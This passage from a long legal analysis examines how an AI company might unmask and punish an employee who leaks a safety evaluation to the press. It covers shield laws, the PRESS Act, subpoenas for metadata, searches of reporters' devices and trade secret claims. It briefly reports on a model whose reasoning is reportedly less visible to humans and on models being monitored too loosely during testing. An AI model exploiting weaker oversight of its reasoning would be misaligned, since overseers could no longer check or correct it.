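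If the Court refuses the petition, the fines will resume, and Cooper could impose harsher penalties, including jail. The refusal would set no precedent. Federal courts in Washington would still have to apply the two-part test, while those in New York and California could adopt it or develop a more protective one. The engineer would therefore take a greater risk by talking to a reporter who works in Washington than to one in New York, because the company's subpoena would probably go before a judge bound by *Lee*.

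If the Court takes the case and rules for Herridge, federal judges might have to consider the importance of the story even after a plaintiff has exhausted the alternatives. This would give the engineer the argument that the California court discussed but did not need in Apple's case. A ruling based on the First Amendment or Rule 501 should also apply to trade secret suits, but a ruling about the Privacy Act alone would help the engineer much less.

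Herridge might gain nothing from such a ruling. Cooper wrote that he would have ordered her to answer even if he had weighed all the interests she listed. He thought her national security concerns "ring hollow", because exposing an official who mishandles sensitive records would probably make the country safer. Chen's lawyers argue that this makes the case a poor one for the Court to take. The engineer might not benefit either, since a judge who balances interests may still side with the company.

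If the Court rules for Chen, it might simply approve the two-part test, which would probably lead the other circuits to adopt it. A company that had questioned its staff thoroughly could then expect to get the source's name in any federal court, however alarming the evaluation was. The Court could also go further and hold that reporters have no First Amendment privilege in civil cases. Only the ordinary limits on discovery, which prevent irrelevant or unduly burdensome demands, would then protect the reporter.

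Even the broad ruling would leave state shield laws in place, because states created them independently of the First Amendment. California's qualified privilege from Mitchell would probably survive as well, because it rests partly on the state constitution. But the difference between state and federal court would grow much larger, giving companies even more reason to plead a federal claim.

### OpenAI's request for reporters' notes

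OpenAI has already sought reporting material from the New York Times, though not to find a leaker. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copyright infringement over training AI models on its articles. In July 2024 OpenAI asked the court to make the Times produce reporters' notes, interview memos and other files behind the articles in the suit. OpenAI said it needed them to see how much of each article was the newspaper's original work.

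The New York Times refused OpenAI's request for the notes behind its articles and called it a threat to press freedom, according to Complete Music Update's *New York Times rejects Open AI's unreasonable demand for journalists' sources*. The notes could have identified confidential sources for any of those articles, but OpenAI wanted them for a copyright defence, so the dispute is not a precedent for unmasking an AI company's employee.

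The Times's copyright lawsuit shows how a reporter's files can become relevant to a case that has nothing to do with a leak. Copyright is federal law, so New York's shield law would not automatically govern a request for those files. A newspaper that sues over its own articles also has a weaker objection to questions about how it wrote them than one that is only a witness. If an AI company obtained a reporter's notes in a case like this, the notes might happen to include a conversation with one of the company's own employees. A judge could reduce that risk by letting only the company's outside lawyers see the notes, or by allowing the newspaper to black out names.

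### The PRESS Act

Congress could end the difference between state and federal court by passing a federal shield law. The PRESS Act, introduced in both chambers in 2023 as H.R. 4250 and S. 2074, came closest recently. It would have barred federal courts and agencies from compelling a journalist to identify a source or hand over information obtained through reporting. It would also have restricted demands to phone and internet companies for journalists' records.

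The PRESS Act defined journalists by what they do, covering people who regularly gather or publish news or information of public interest for the public. An AI newsletter writer would probably have qualified, but a researcher who published a single report on a leaked evaluation might not have.

A judge could have ordered disclosure only after a hearing, and only if it was necessary to prevent an act of terrorism against the United States or identify its perpetrator, or to prevent a threat of imminent violence, serious injury or death. The bill did not bar defamation suits under state law or investigations of journalists suspected of crimes. It had no exception for trade secrets, so a company suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act could not have gotten the engineer's name from the reporter, even if it had questioned every employee. If the file explained how to make a weapon, the company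 might have invoked the imminent-harm exception, but it would have had to show that naming the source would help prevent the harm.

The bill offered stronger protection than Stewart proposed in Branzburg, but it is open to the objection Chen's lawyers make. It had no exception for Privacy Act plaintiffs, so someone in Chen's position could have lost the best evidence of who had wronged her.

The House passed the PRESS Act by voice vote in January 2024. That November Donald Trump, then president-elect, told Republicans to kill it. In December its supporters asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Tom Cotton objected. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

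## Finding the source without the reporter

The PRESS Act would have kept a company from learning the engineer's name from the reporter. But people and companies that never promised the engineer confidentiality hold much of the evidence about a leak. They include the employer, the engineer's colleagues, phone and internet companies, and anyone else the engineer confided in. Their records or answers could identify the engineer even if the reporter says nothing.

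| Evidence | Who holds it | What limits the company's access | Does a shield law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs, work email and chat | The company | Very little | No |
| Employees' testimony | The engineer and colleagues | Needs a lawsuit; the right against self-incrimination | No |
| Contents of private messages | Email and social media companies | The Stored Communications Act | Rarely needed while the Act applies |
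| Records of who contacted whom | Phone and internet companies | Discovery rules, some state privacy laws, the First Amendment | Unclear |
| Files of an advocacy group | The group | Relevance and burden; freedom of association | Only if the group counts as a journalist |
| A reporter's devices | The reporter | Only the government can get a search warrant | In some states |

### The company's own records

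A company can start searching its own systems as soon as the story appears, without a lawsuit or a judge's permission. The Stored Communications Act, which kept Apple from getting PowerPage's emails, lets an employer read messages stored on a system it provides. New York employers can monitor staff email and internet use as long as they have given written notice.

These records can be enough to identify a source without a reporter's testimony. In 2017 The Intercept, a news site, obtained a secret National Security Agency report on Russian hacking and showed a copy to the government before publishing it. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. One of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had also emailed The Intercept from her work computer, apparently about a podcast. FBI agents questioned her at home, and she confessed before the story ran.

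OpenAI may have automated part of this work. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the company's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team feeds a news article into the system, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is not known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

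A search like this produces only a list of people who could have leaked, and it would miss someone who learned about the launch dispute from a conversation. But the company can dismiss at-will staff on a strong suspicion, without proof that would satisfy a court, so it might dismiss the wrong person.

Some companies have also marked their documents to find out who leaks them. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had caught a leaker by sending employees emails that looked identical but each had a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences.

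Employees' personal accounts are better protected. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for access to them, but it lets employers request social media content they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. A lawsuit can weaken the protection further. In the New York Times's copyright case, OpenAI argued that section 980 put its employees' messages on X beyond its control. According to SDNY Blog, a magistrate judge nonetheless ordered the defendants to produce employees' direct messages. The Times wanted evidence about copyright, but lawyers who collect messages for that purpose may also find an employee's conversation with a reporter.

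### Questioning employees

Before suing anyone, a company can ask its employees whether they talked to the reporter. Lying in such an interview isn't perjury, but an employee who refuses to answer may lose their job. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, except in some investigations of theft and similar losses. California doesn't let employers make a test a condition of keeping a job.

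Questioning people under oath, which Apple never did, normally requires a lawsuit. The engineer's colleagues would have to answer as well. If the engineer had told a friend on the safety team about the leak, the friend would have no privilege to withhold that conversation, even after promising to keep it secret.

The engineer could refuse to answer only by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which requires a real risk of prosecution. An engineer who had copied a confidential file might face that risk, but one who had described the dispute from memory probably would not, and would have to answer or risk contempt. A jury in a federal civil case may draw conclusions from a defendant's refusal to answer, but California's evidence law forbids this.

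### Phone and internet companies

The contents of a message are what the sender wrote or attached. Metadata is information about the message, such as who sent it, to whom and when. Metadata could show that the engineer, one of eight people who had read an evaluation, had exchanged twelve messages with the reporter in the week before the story. It would not show that the engineer had leaked the evaluation, but few companies would need more evidence.

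*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU filed in a dispute over LinkedIn records, explains that the Stored Communications Act sets different requirements depending on what information the government wants. Prosecutors can get basic subscriber details, such as a customer's name, with a subpoena. For other records about a customer, they need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. They need a warrant to read the contents of messages.

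The Act restricts private companies more than prosecutors when they seek the contents of messages, but less when they seek metadata. A company can't get contents with a civil subpoena, as Apple found, though the pending Snap case may change that. But it may be able to subpoena metadata that prosecutors would need a court order to get. The judge supervising the lawsuit can still refuse a demand that is irrelevant or too broad.

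State law may add protection. In a California state case, a subpoena for an individual's phone company records is invalid unless the customer has signed a consent form. Federal courts follow their own discovery rules, which gives a company another reason to sue there.

Under Gonzales, the reporter could claim the same privilege for phone records held by a telephone company as for records the reporter holds. But California's immunity from contempt might not help, because the phone company is not a journalist and may not want to resist. An AI company can also avoid the issue by subpoenaing a suspected employee's phone records instead of the reporter's. A call between the two appears in both sets of records, and the newspaper may never hear about the subpoena.

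A source who publishes anonymously online has some protection of their own. In Krinsky v. Doe 6 (2008), a California appeals court held that a company executive could not unmask an anonymous critic without first producing evidence for each part of her libel claim. This protection came from the critic's own right to speak anonymously, so it did not depend on a journalist. It is less clear how much it would help the engineer, who sent a document privately and may have had a contractual duty not to.

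Companies have sometimes got phone records illegally. In 2005 and 2006, investigators working for Hewlett-Packard impersonated directors and journalists to get their call records from phone companies. The investigators identified the director who had been talking to the press, and he left the board. The company later paid $14.5 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general, and Congress made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by deception.

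### The LinkedIn ruling

On 10 November 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, limited government demands for journalists' metadata. A news organisation had published an article about a secret American military operation abroad, and prosecutors wanted to know who had leaked the information. They asked LinkedIn for 18 months of journalists' messaging records, which would show whom the journalists had contacted but not what anyone had said (Yemi, 2026, *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ's secret records grab*). Court records do not name the outlet. News reports have suggested a connection to the Navy SEAL story for which prosecutors subpoenaed Matthew Cole (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026, *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*).

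Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Court Says Trump Can't Use Leaks To Justify Spying* (2026), reported that the demand covered both the article's writers and journalists with any possible link to them around the time they drafted it. District Judge Elizabeth Hanes approved the demand and barred LinkedIn from telling anyone about it for a year. LinkedIn challenged the order on its users' behalf.

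Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, called the order "substantially overbroad". The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories during those 18 months. The records might identify the leaker, but they would also identify every other confidential source who had contacted the journalists on LinkedIn. Free Speech Center's *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026) quotes Wilkinson as warning that collecting reporters' records wholesale would be "inimical to democratic health". He also criticised the idea that a judge may approve a request simply because the records are easy to compile.

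The court refused LinkedIn's request to cancel the order entirely. Hanes must instead narrow it, weighing the government's interest in national security against the First Amendment's protection for the press. She must also reconsider whether LinkedIn may notify a lawyer for the news organisation. Wilkinson wrote that Hanes had been right to give the investigation considerable latitude, so the government may still get records that concern the article.

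The ruling therefore protects a journalist's other sources much more than the source of the story under investigation. A narrower order might cover only the authors' contacts, in the few weeks before publication, with people who knew about the operation. It would expose few uninvolved people and would probably still identify the leaker.

### From a leak inquiry to a private lawsuit

Only the government can apply for the type of order at issue in the LinkedIn case, so an AI company could not use one, but the court's First Amendment reasoning should carry over better to a company's subpoena. When a judge enforces a private party's subpoena, the government is still compelling disclosure, and exposing every source a reporter had over 18 months would do the same damage no matter who asked for the list. A company's interest in disclosure is also weaker, because it is protecting its business rather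 than military secrets.

But a well-advised company would request much less than 18 months of records. It knows who had access to the evaluation and when the story appeared, so it could ask LinkedIn only whether any of eight named employees had exchanged messages with the reporter in the month before publication. That request would expose almost nobody except the engineer, and the reporter would have to rely on the exhaustion requirement or the importance of the story to defeat it. The Fourth Circuit's decision binds only courts in its own states. A judge in California or New York may find it persuasive but can reach a different conclusion.

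Private suits are usually less secret than leak investigations, because a company can't normally get a gag order like the one LinkedIn received. Even so, the engineer may have to rely on a provider to object. The ACLU argues that many users have no other way to fight an unlawful order. LinkedIn was willing to fight for more than a year, but PowerPage's email host volunteered to help Apple.

### Subpoenas to people who are not journalists

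An employee worried about safety may talk to an advocacy group before or instead of a newspaper. If the group has no claim to be a news publisher, a shield law will not protect its notes and emails. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025 show how a company could seek such files in a case unrelated to any leak.

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had helped draft SB 53, which the California legislature was then considering.

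thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post that is strongly critical of the company, reproduces the nine requests. Most of them concerned Musk, his associates or Meta. One asked for documents showing all of Encode's funders, and another for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI. Calvin said this included his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He called the subpoena an attempt to intimidate critics.

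The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had organised an open letter about the restructuring, received a similar demand, as did its founder, Tyler Johnston. He said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. One was the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on their whistleblowing policies.

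OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or a competitor was funding or coordinating with its critics. He called subpoenas a routine step for an organisation that joins a lawsuit, and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate what the other side will produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

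Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk and funding but poorly fits the request about SB 53, since most of Encode's messages about a state bill would have had nothing to do with Musk. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was looking for a leaker. But if one of its engineers had emailed Encode about how SB 53 might apply to an unsafe launch, the request as written would have covered that email.

Encode objected and did not hand over its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, and Kwon later said discovery had closed. A nonprofit in this position can argue that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, and can invoke the First Amendment right of association that protected the NAACP's membership lists. In Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), the Ninth Circuit used that right to protect a political campaign's internal messages. It limited its ruling to private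 communications within the campaign, so an email to a nonprofit from an AI company employee is harder to protect. Encode had only three full-time staff, and a group that small might give up some documents rather than pay for a long dispute.

Chatbots create similar records. Halgand-Mishra, who heads The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, writes in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) that several people came to her organisation on ChatGPT's recommendation, and she worries about how much they had told it. A federal court has already ordered OpenAI to produce user logs in a copyright case, and an employer could ask for a whistleblower's chats in the same way. Attorney-client privilege would not necessarily cover the chats, even if the whistleblower later showed them to a lawyer.

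### Searches of reporters' homes and devices

A subpoena gives a reporter time to object before anyone sees a document, but a search warrant lets officers take the reporter's phone before the reporter can object. In Zurcher v. Stanford Daily (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a warrant to search a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration, although nobody suspected the paper of a crime. White wrote the majority opinion, as he had in Branzburg.

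Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980. It generally forbids federal and state officers to search for or seize a journalist's work product or documents in a criminal investigation, so they have to use a subpoena instead. The Act protects people who intend to publish a "newspaper, book, broadcast, or other similar form of public communication", a broader group than many shield laws cover. Its exceptions include searches needed to prevent death or serious injury and cases where the journalist is a suspect.

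The exception for suspects does not usually apply when the only suspected crime is receiving or possessing the information. Congress allowed searches in such cases for national defence information and classified material, but not for trade secrets. A reporter who received an AI company's evaluation would therefore be better protected from a search than one who received a military secret. Prosecutors could still argue that a stolen file is the fruit of a crime, which the Act does not protect, or that the reporter helped steal it.

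The Act works only if judges know it may apply. On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her electronic devices. They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor whom agents had arrested six days earlier on a charge of unlawfully keeping national defence information. The government said Natanson was not a target, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Disciplinary complaint against Gordon D. Kromberg* (2026). The complaint accuses Kromberg, the prosecutor who applied for the warrant, of misconduct.

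Magistrate Judge William Porter had approved the warrant. In February he criticised the government's "failure to identify and analyze" the Privacy Protection Act in its application, Common Dreams (2026) reported. He decided that the court would search the devices itself instead of letting the government do it. But Porter did not say the search had been illegal. *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (Abufarha, 2026) notes that Porter was unsure whether the Act applied to Natanson, or whether he would have refused the warrant if prosecutors had mentioned it.

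The Justice Department objected that a search by a judge was unworkable and violated the separation of powers. It wanted a filter team of government staff to remove privileged material before investigators saw the rest. In May a district judge rejected these objections in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The government did not dispute that the devices probably held information about Natanson's confidential sources and her colleagues' sources, according to *E.D.Va.: WaPo reporter's SW was overbroad and 1A protected*. Even a filter team would have exposed those sources to government employees.

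In Minnesota, another magistrate judge, John Docherty, rejected all five of the Justice Department's search warrant applications in an investigation of a church protest, including those for the YouTube accounts of journalists Don Lemon and Georgia Fort. He too faulted prosecutors for not disclosing the Act (Combs, 2026, *Federal Judge Rejects Trump DOJ Search Warrants Targeting Don Lemon*).

An AI company can't get a search warrant, but it can report a theft to the police, who can seek one. In 2010 Gizmodo, a technology site, paid $5,000 for a prototype iPhone that an Apple engineer had left in a bar. Apple contacted the authorities, and police in California searched the home of Gizmodo editor Jason Chen and took his computers. Gizmodo's parent company argued that the search was illegal because California law bars warrants for material covered by the state's shield law. Prosecutors withdrew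 the warrant that July under an agreement that Chen would voluntarily provide some material, and they never charged him. Theft was easier to allege in that case than it would be with a copied evaluation, because Apple was missing a physical object.

### When the reporter breaks the promise

A newspaper can also name its source without pressure from a court. In October 1982 Dan Cohen, who worked for the Republican candidate for governor of Minnesota, gave reporters at two newspapers old court records about a Democratic candidate. The records showed a charge of unlawful assembly that prosecutors had dropped and a petty theft conviction that a court had later set aside. The reporters promised not to name Cohen, but editors at both papers overruled them because they thought his role in the late campaign attack was news. His employer, an advertising agency, fired him the day the stories appeared.

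Cohen sued, and a jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. Minnesota's courts threw out both awards. In Cohen v. Cowles Media Co. (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bar his claim. White, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the law on keeping promises applies to everyone, including the press. He had used the same reasoning in Branzburg, where it instead required reporters to break their promises to sources. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the source's identity could help voters judge the candidates and that the public's interest in it outweighed the promise.

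The Minnesota Supreme Court restored the $200,000 the next year under promissory estoppel. This doctrine lets a person recover for a broken promise, even without a formal contract, if they relied on the promise, the person who made it should have expected them to, and not enforcing it would be unjust.

The claim can also cover a reporter who keeps a source's name secret but publishes enough detail to identify the source. Jill Ruzicka told Glamour magazine about sexual abuse by her therapist after a writer promised to disguise her. The article changed her surname but kept her first name and described her as a lawyer who had served on a state task force. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that her promissory estoppel claim could go to trial. If our reporter promised to disguise the engineer and then wrote that the source was one of two women on the safety team, the engineer might have a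 similar claim.

The engineer would have a harder case if the reporter gave up the name under a valid court order, because a court is unlikely to enforce a promise to disobey another court. The newspaper could also argue that the engineer lost the job for breaching a confidentiality agreement, so leaving the engineer with the loss would not be unjust. Cohen had broken no such agreement when he handed over public court records. An engineer who overcame these objections might recover much more than Cohen did, because the losses could include unvested equity worth far more than a year's salary.

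## What a company can do to a source it has identified

Once the company knows that the engineer gave the evaluation to the newspaper, it can immediately fire the engineer and keep the unvested equity without going to court. It can also sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, or ask prosecutors to bring charges. Those options are harder because the company or the government has to prove its case.

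| Action | What the company or prosecutor must show | What the engineer could face | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Nothing, if the job is at will | Loss of the job and future pay | The firing violated a public policy found in law |
| Taking equity | That the plan's terms allow it | Loss of unvested units and sometimes vested options | The engineer had already earned it |
| Contract claim | A valid agreement, a breach and a resulting loss | Damages; an order to stop disclosing | Public policy; no provable loss |
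| Civil trade secret claim | A secret with economic value, reasonable efforts to protect it, and wrongful disclosure | Damages, tripled in the worst cases; an injunction; legal fees | The evaluation is not a trade secret |
| Prosecution under 18 U.S.C. section 1832 | A trade secret, intent to benefit someone else economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner would be harmed | Up to ten years in prison; a fine | The engineer did not mean anyone to profit |

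### Dismissal

California law treats a job with no fixed term as at will. The main limit on dismissing at-will staff comes from Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield (1980), in which the California Supreme Court let a worker sue an oil company that he said had fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. An employee who proves that a substantial reason for the dismissal violated public policy can recover lost pay, compensation for distress and sometimes punitive damages. The policy must come from a constitution, statute or regulation, and it must benefit the public rather than only the employer.

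Richard Green's case is the closest to the engineer's. He inspected aircraft parts for Ralee Engineering and told managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The company later dismissed him. In Green v. Ralee Engineering (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed his claim because federal aviation safety regulations expressed a public policy against shipping such parts.

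An AI engineer would have fewer regulations to cite, although a launch that broke the company's published safety framework might be enough under SB 53. The bigger problem is that Green complained to his managers. If the engineer had objected internally and then gone to the newspaper, the company would say it fired the engineer for the leak, and a jury would have to decide how much the earlier objection mattered. Someone who only complained internally has a simpler case. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued in California state court, claiming the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

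### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

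The inquiry that led to the dismissals reportedly began with a September article in The Information about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve its performance but make its reasoning less visible to humans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The team found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

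OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built (Constantin, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, 2026). The company later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

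Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being The Information's source and write that they acted within "the working norms of the time". They also say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their individual accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked the IT department to remove when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI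 fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The three explanations may differ because OpenAI found several unrelated violations, or because it wanted to remove three people and looked for a reason in each case. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons.

Neither METR nor Greenblatt is a journalist, so the dismissals are poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat a proven source for a newspaper. They are better evidence of how little a shield law can do for a source. OpenAI looked for a news site's source and dismissed three people, and nothing suggests that it subpoenaed the reporter. If the three people's denial is true, employees can also lose their jobs in a leak inquiry without having spoken to the press. No court has ruled on whether the dismissals were lawful.

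Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked for a promise that the company would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. By early December there was no sign of a public reply, or of a lawsuit by any of the three.

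OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

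### Equity

A dismissed employee's equity stops vesting. In Schachter v. Citigroup (2009), a stockbroker had taken part of his pay in restricted shares and resigned before they vested. The California Supreme Court held that Citigroup could keep the shares because he had not yet earned them. The engineer would probably lose the unvested units for the same reason, but if the dismissal was unlawful, the damages could include their value.

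The engineer has a much better claim to vested equity, but it still depends on the plan's terms. Many plans give departing staff only about 90 days to exercise vested options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), and some cancel those options if the company dismisses the holder for cause. As with dismissal, the company can act first, and the engineer has to sue to challenge it.

### The confidentiality agreement

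To win a contract claim in California, the company must show that it had a valid agreement and kept its side of it, that the engineer broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. Giving the evaluation to a reporter is an obvious breach, but the loss is harder to prove. If customers left because the evaluation was accurate, the company would have to show how much of the damage came from the leak rather than the product. It can't recover punitive damages for breach of contract, but it can ask for a court order forbidding further disclosures.

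Such an order can silence a source for a long time, and it doesn't have to come from a court. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical book about the company in 2025, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer reported that the restrictions were still in force that December. At a London event in November, she mimed sealing her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

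The engineer's main defence would be that enforcing the agreement is against public policy. Courts can refuse to enforce a promise if the public interest clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In Lachman v. Sperry-Sun (1972), a surveying company promised to keep its findings about an oil well secret, then told the neighbours that the well ran under their land. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because it helped to conceal wrongdoing.

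This defence works best for a source who reveals illegal conduct and takes no more than necessary. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from her employer, a General Dynamics company, to support a claim that it had defrauded the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse such copying, but thought anyone relying on the defence would have to explain why they needed the documents. Cafasso wanted the files for a lawsuit, and a court would have to go further to protect a source who gave documents to a newspaper.

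The tobacco company Brown & Williamson sued its former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, in 1995 after he talked to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* about what the company knew of the dangers of smoking. The company dropped the suit in 1997 as part of a settlement between cigarette makers and the states, so no court used the case to decide whether public health excuses a source who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

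California has put part of the public policy defence into a statute. Since 2022 employers generally may not require staff to sign agreements that stop them disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". Legislators were mainly thinking of harassment and discrimination, but the definition covers any conduct an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, and the law does not limit whom the employee may tell. The engineer could argue that an illegal launch qualifies. The company would reply that a launch does not happen "in the workplace", and that the statute still lets it protect trade secrets.

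California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech on public issues, might also help the engineer. If the engineer showed that the claim arose from such speech, the company would have to show that it had a reasonable chance of winning, or lose the claim and pay the engineer's legal fees. A company with a signed agreement and clear proof of the leak could probably meet that requirement. The law does not apply to federal claims, so it would not stop a Defend Trade Secrets Act suit.

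### The SEC's rule and the complaint about OpenAI

Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with its staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning employees that they could lose their jobs if they discussed internal investigations without permission from the legal department. The SEC had not found anyone silenced by the warning. It has also applied the rule to private companies, so the rule could apply to AI companies that have not yet listed their shares.

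The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024 relied on this rule. They objected to agreements that appeared to require staff to get the company's permission before going to regulators and to give up any reward from the SEC. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop disclosures to regulators.

The engineer could use the rule to report to the SEC that the company had misled investors about its product's safety. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC, so the company could still enforce the confidentiality agreement against the engineer for the leak to the newspaper.

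### Whether an overruled objection is a trade secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the company must show that the evaluation is a trade secret and that the engineer disclosed it without consent despite a duty to keep it secret. The confidentiality agreement is strong evidence of that duty, and that the company took reasonable steps to protect the evaluation. The engineer would mostly contest whether keeping the information from rivals gives it economic value.

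Some parts of a safety evaluation would easily qualify as trade secrets. A competitor could reuse the test methods, learn from the results how the model was trained, or use the prompts that got past the safeguards to make its own models safer. These are also the details an engineer can most easily leave out when talking to a journalist.

It is much less clear that the company can claim a trade secret in the fact that the safety team objected and managers overruled it. A rival could not use that fact to build anything. The company's best answer is that a rival could profit by telling customers the product is unsafe. The Act's wording gives this argument some support because it refers broadly to anyone who could obtain economic value from the information. But it would turn almost any embarrassing fact about a product into a trade secret, so a court would have good reason to reject it.

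The company's position would be weaker still if the launch was illegal. In 2010 a federal court in California wrote, in a whistleblower's tax case, that commercial law does not protect information about ongoing illegality as a trade secret. Its position would also be weaker if SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the same risk assessment, although the law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

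Real disputes can look a lot like the engineer's. The House Democrats' October letter, Constantin reported, cited a New York Times account of two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees thought the company was monitoring its latest models too loosely during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to meet release dates. It is hard to see how a competitor could use that exchange.

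If the company proved its claim, it could recover its losses and any profit the engineer made. A judge could award up to twice that amount on top, plus legal fees, if the engineer acted wilfully and maliciously. A source who wanted to warn the public has a good argument that they did not act maliciously.

A trade secret claim is also simpler against a source than against a rival. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The engineer, by contrast, could hardly deny knowing that the evaluation was confidential.

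A company may not need to win a lawsuit, or even file one, to harm a source. Tyler Shultz, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, was a confidential source for the Wall Street Journal's reporting that its tests were unreliable. When Theranos began to suspect him, its lawyers accused him of leaking trade secrets. It never sued him, but his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. But a company that does sue has to let the engineer's lawyers question its managers about the launch, and it may want that even less than it wanted the original story.

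### The immunity for confidential reports

Section 1833(b), which Congress added to federal trade secret law in 2016, gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing under seal, which keeps the document out of public view.

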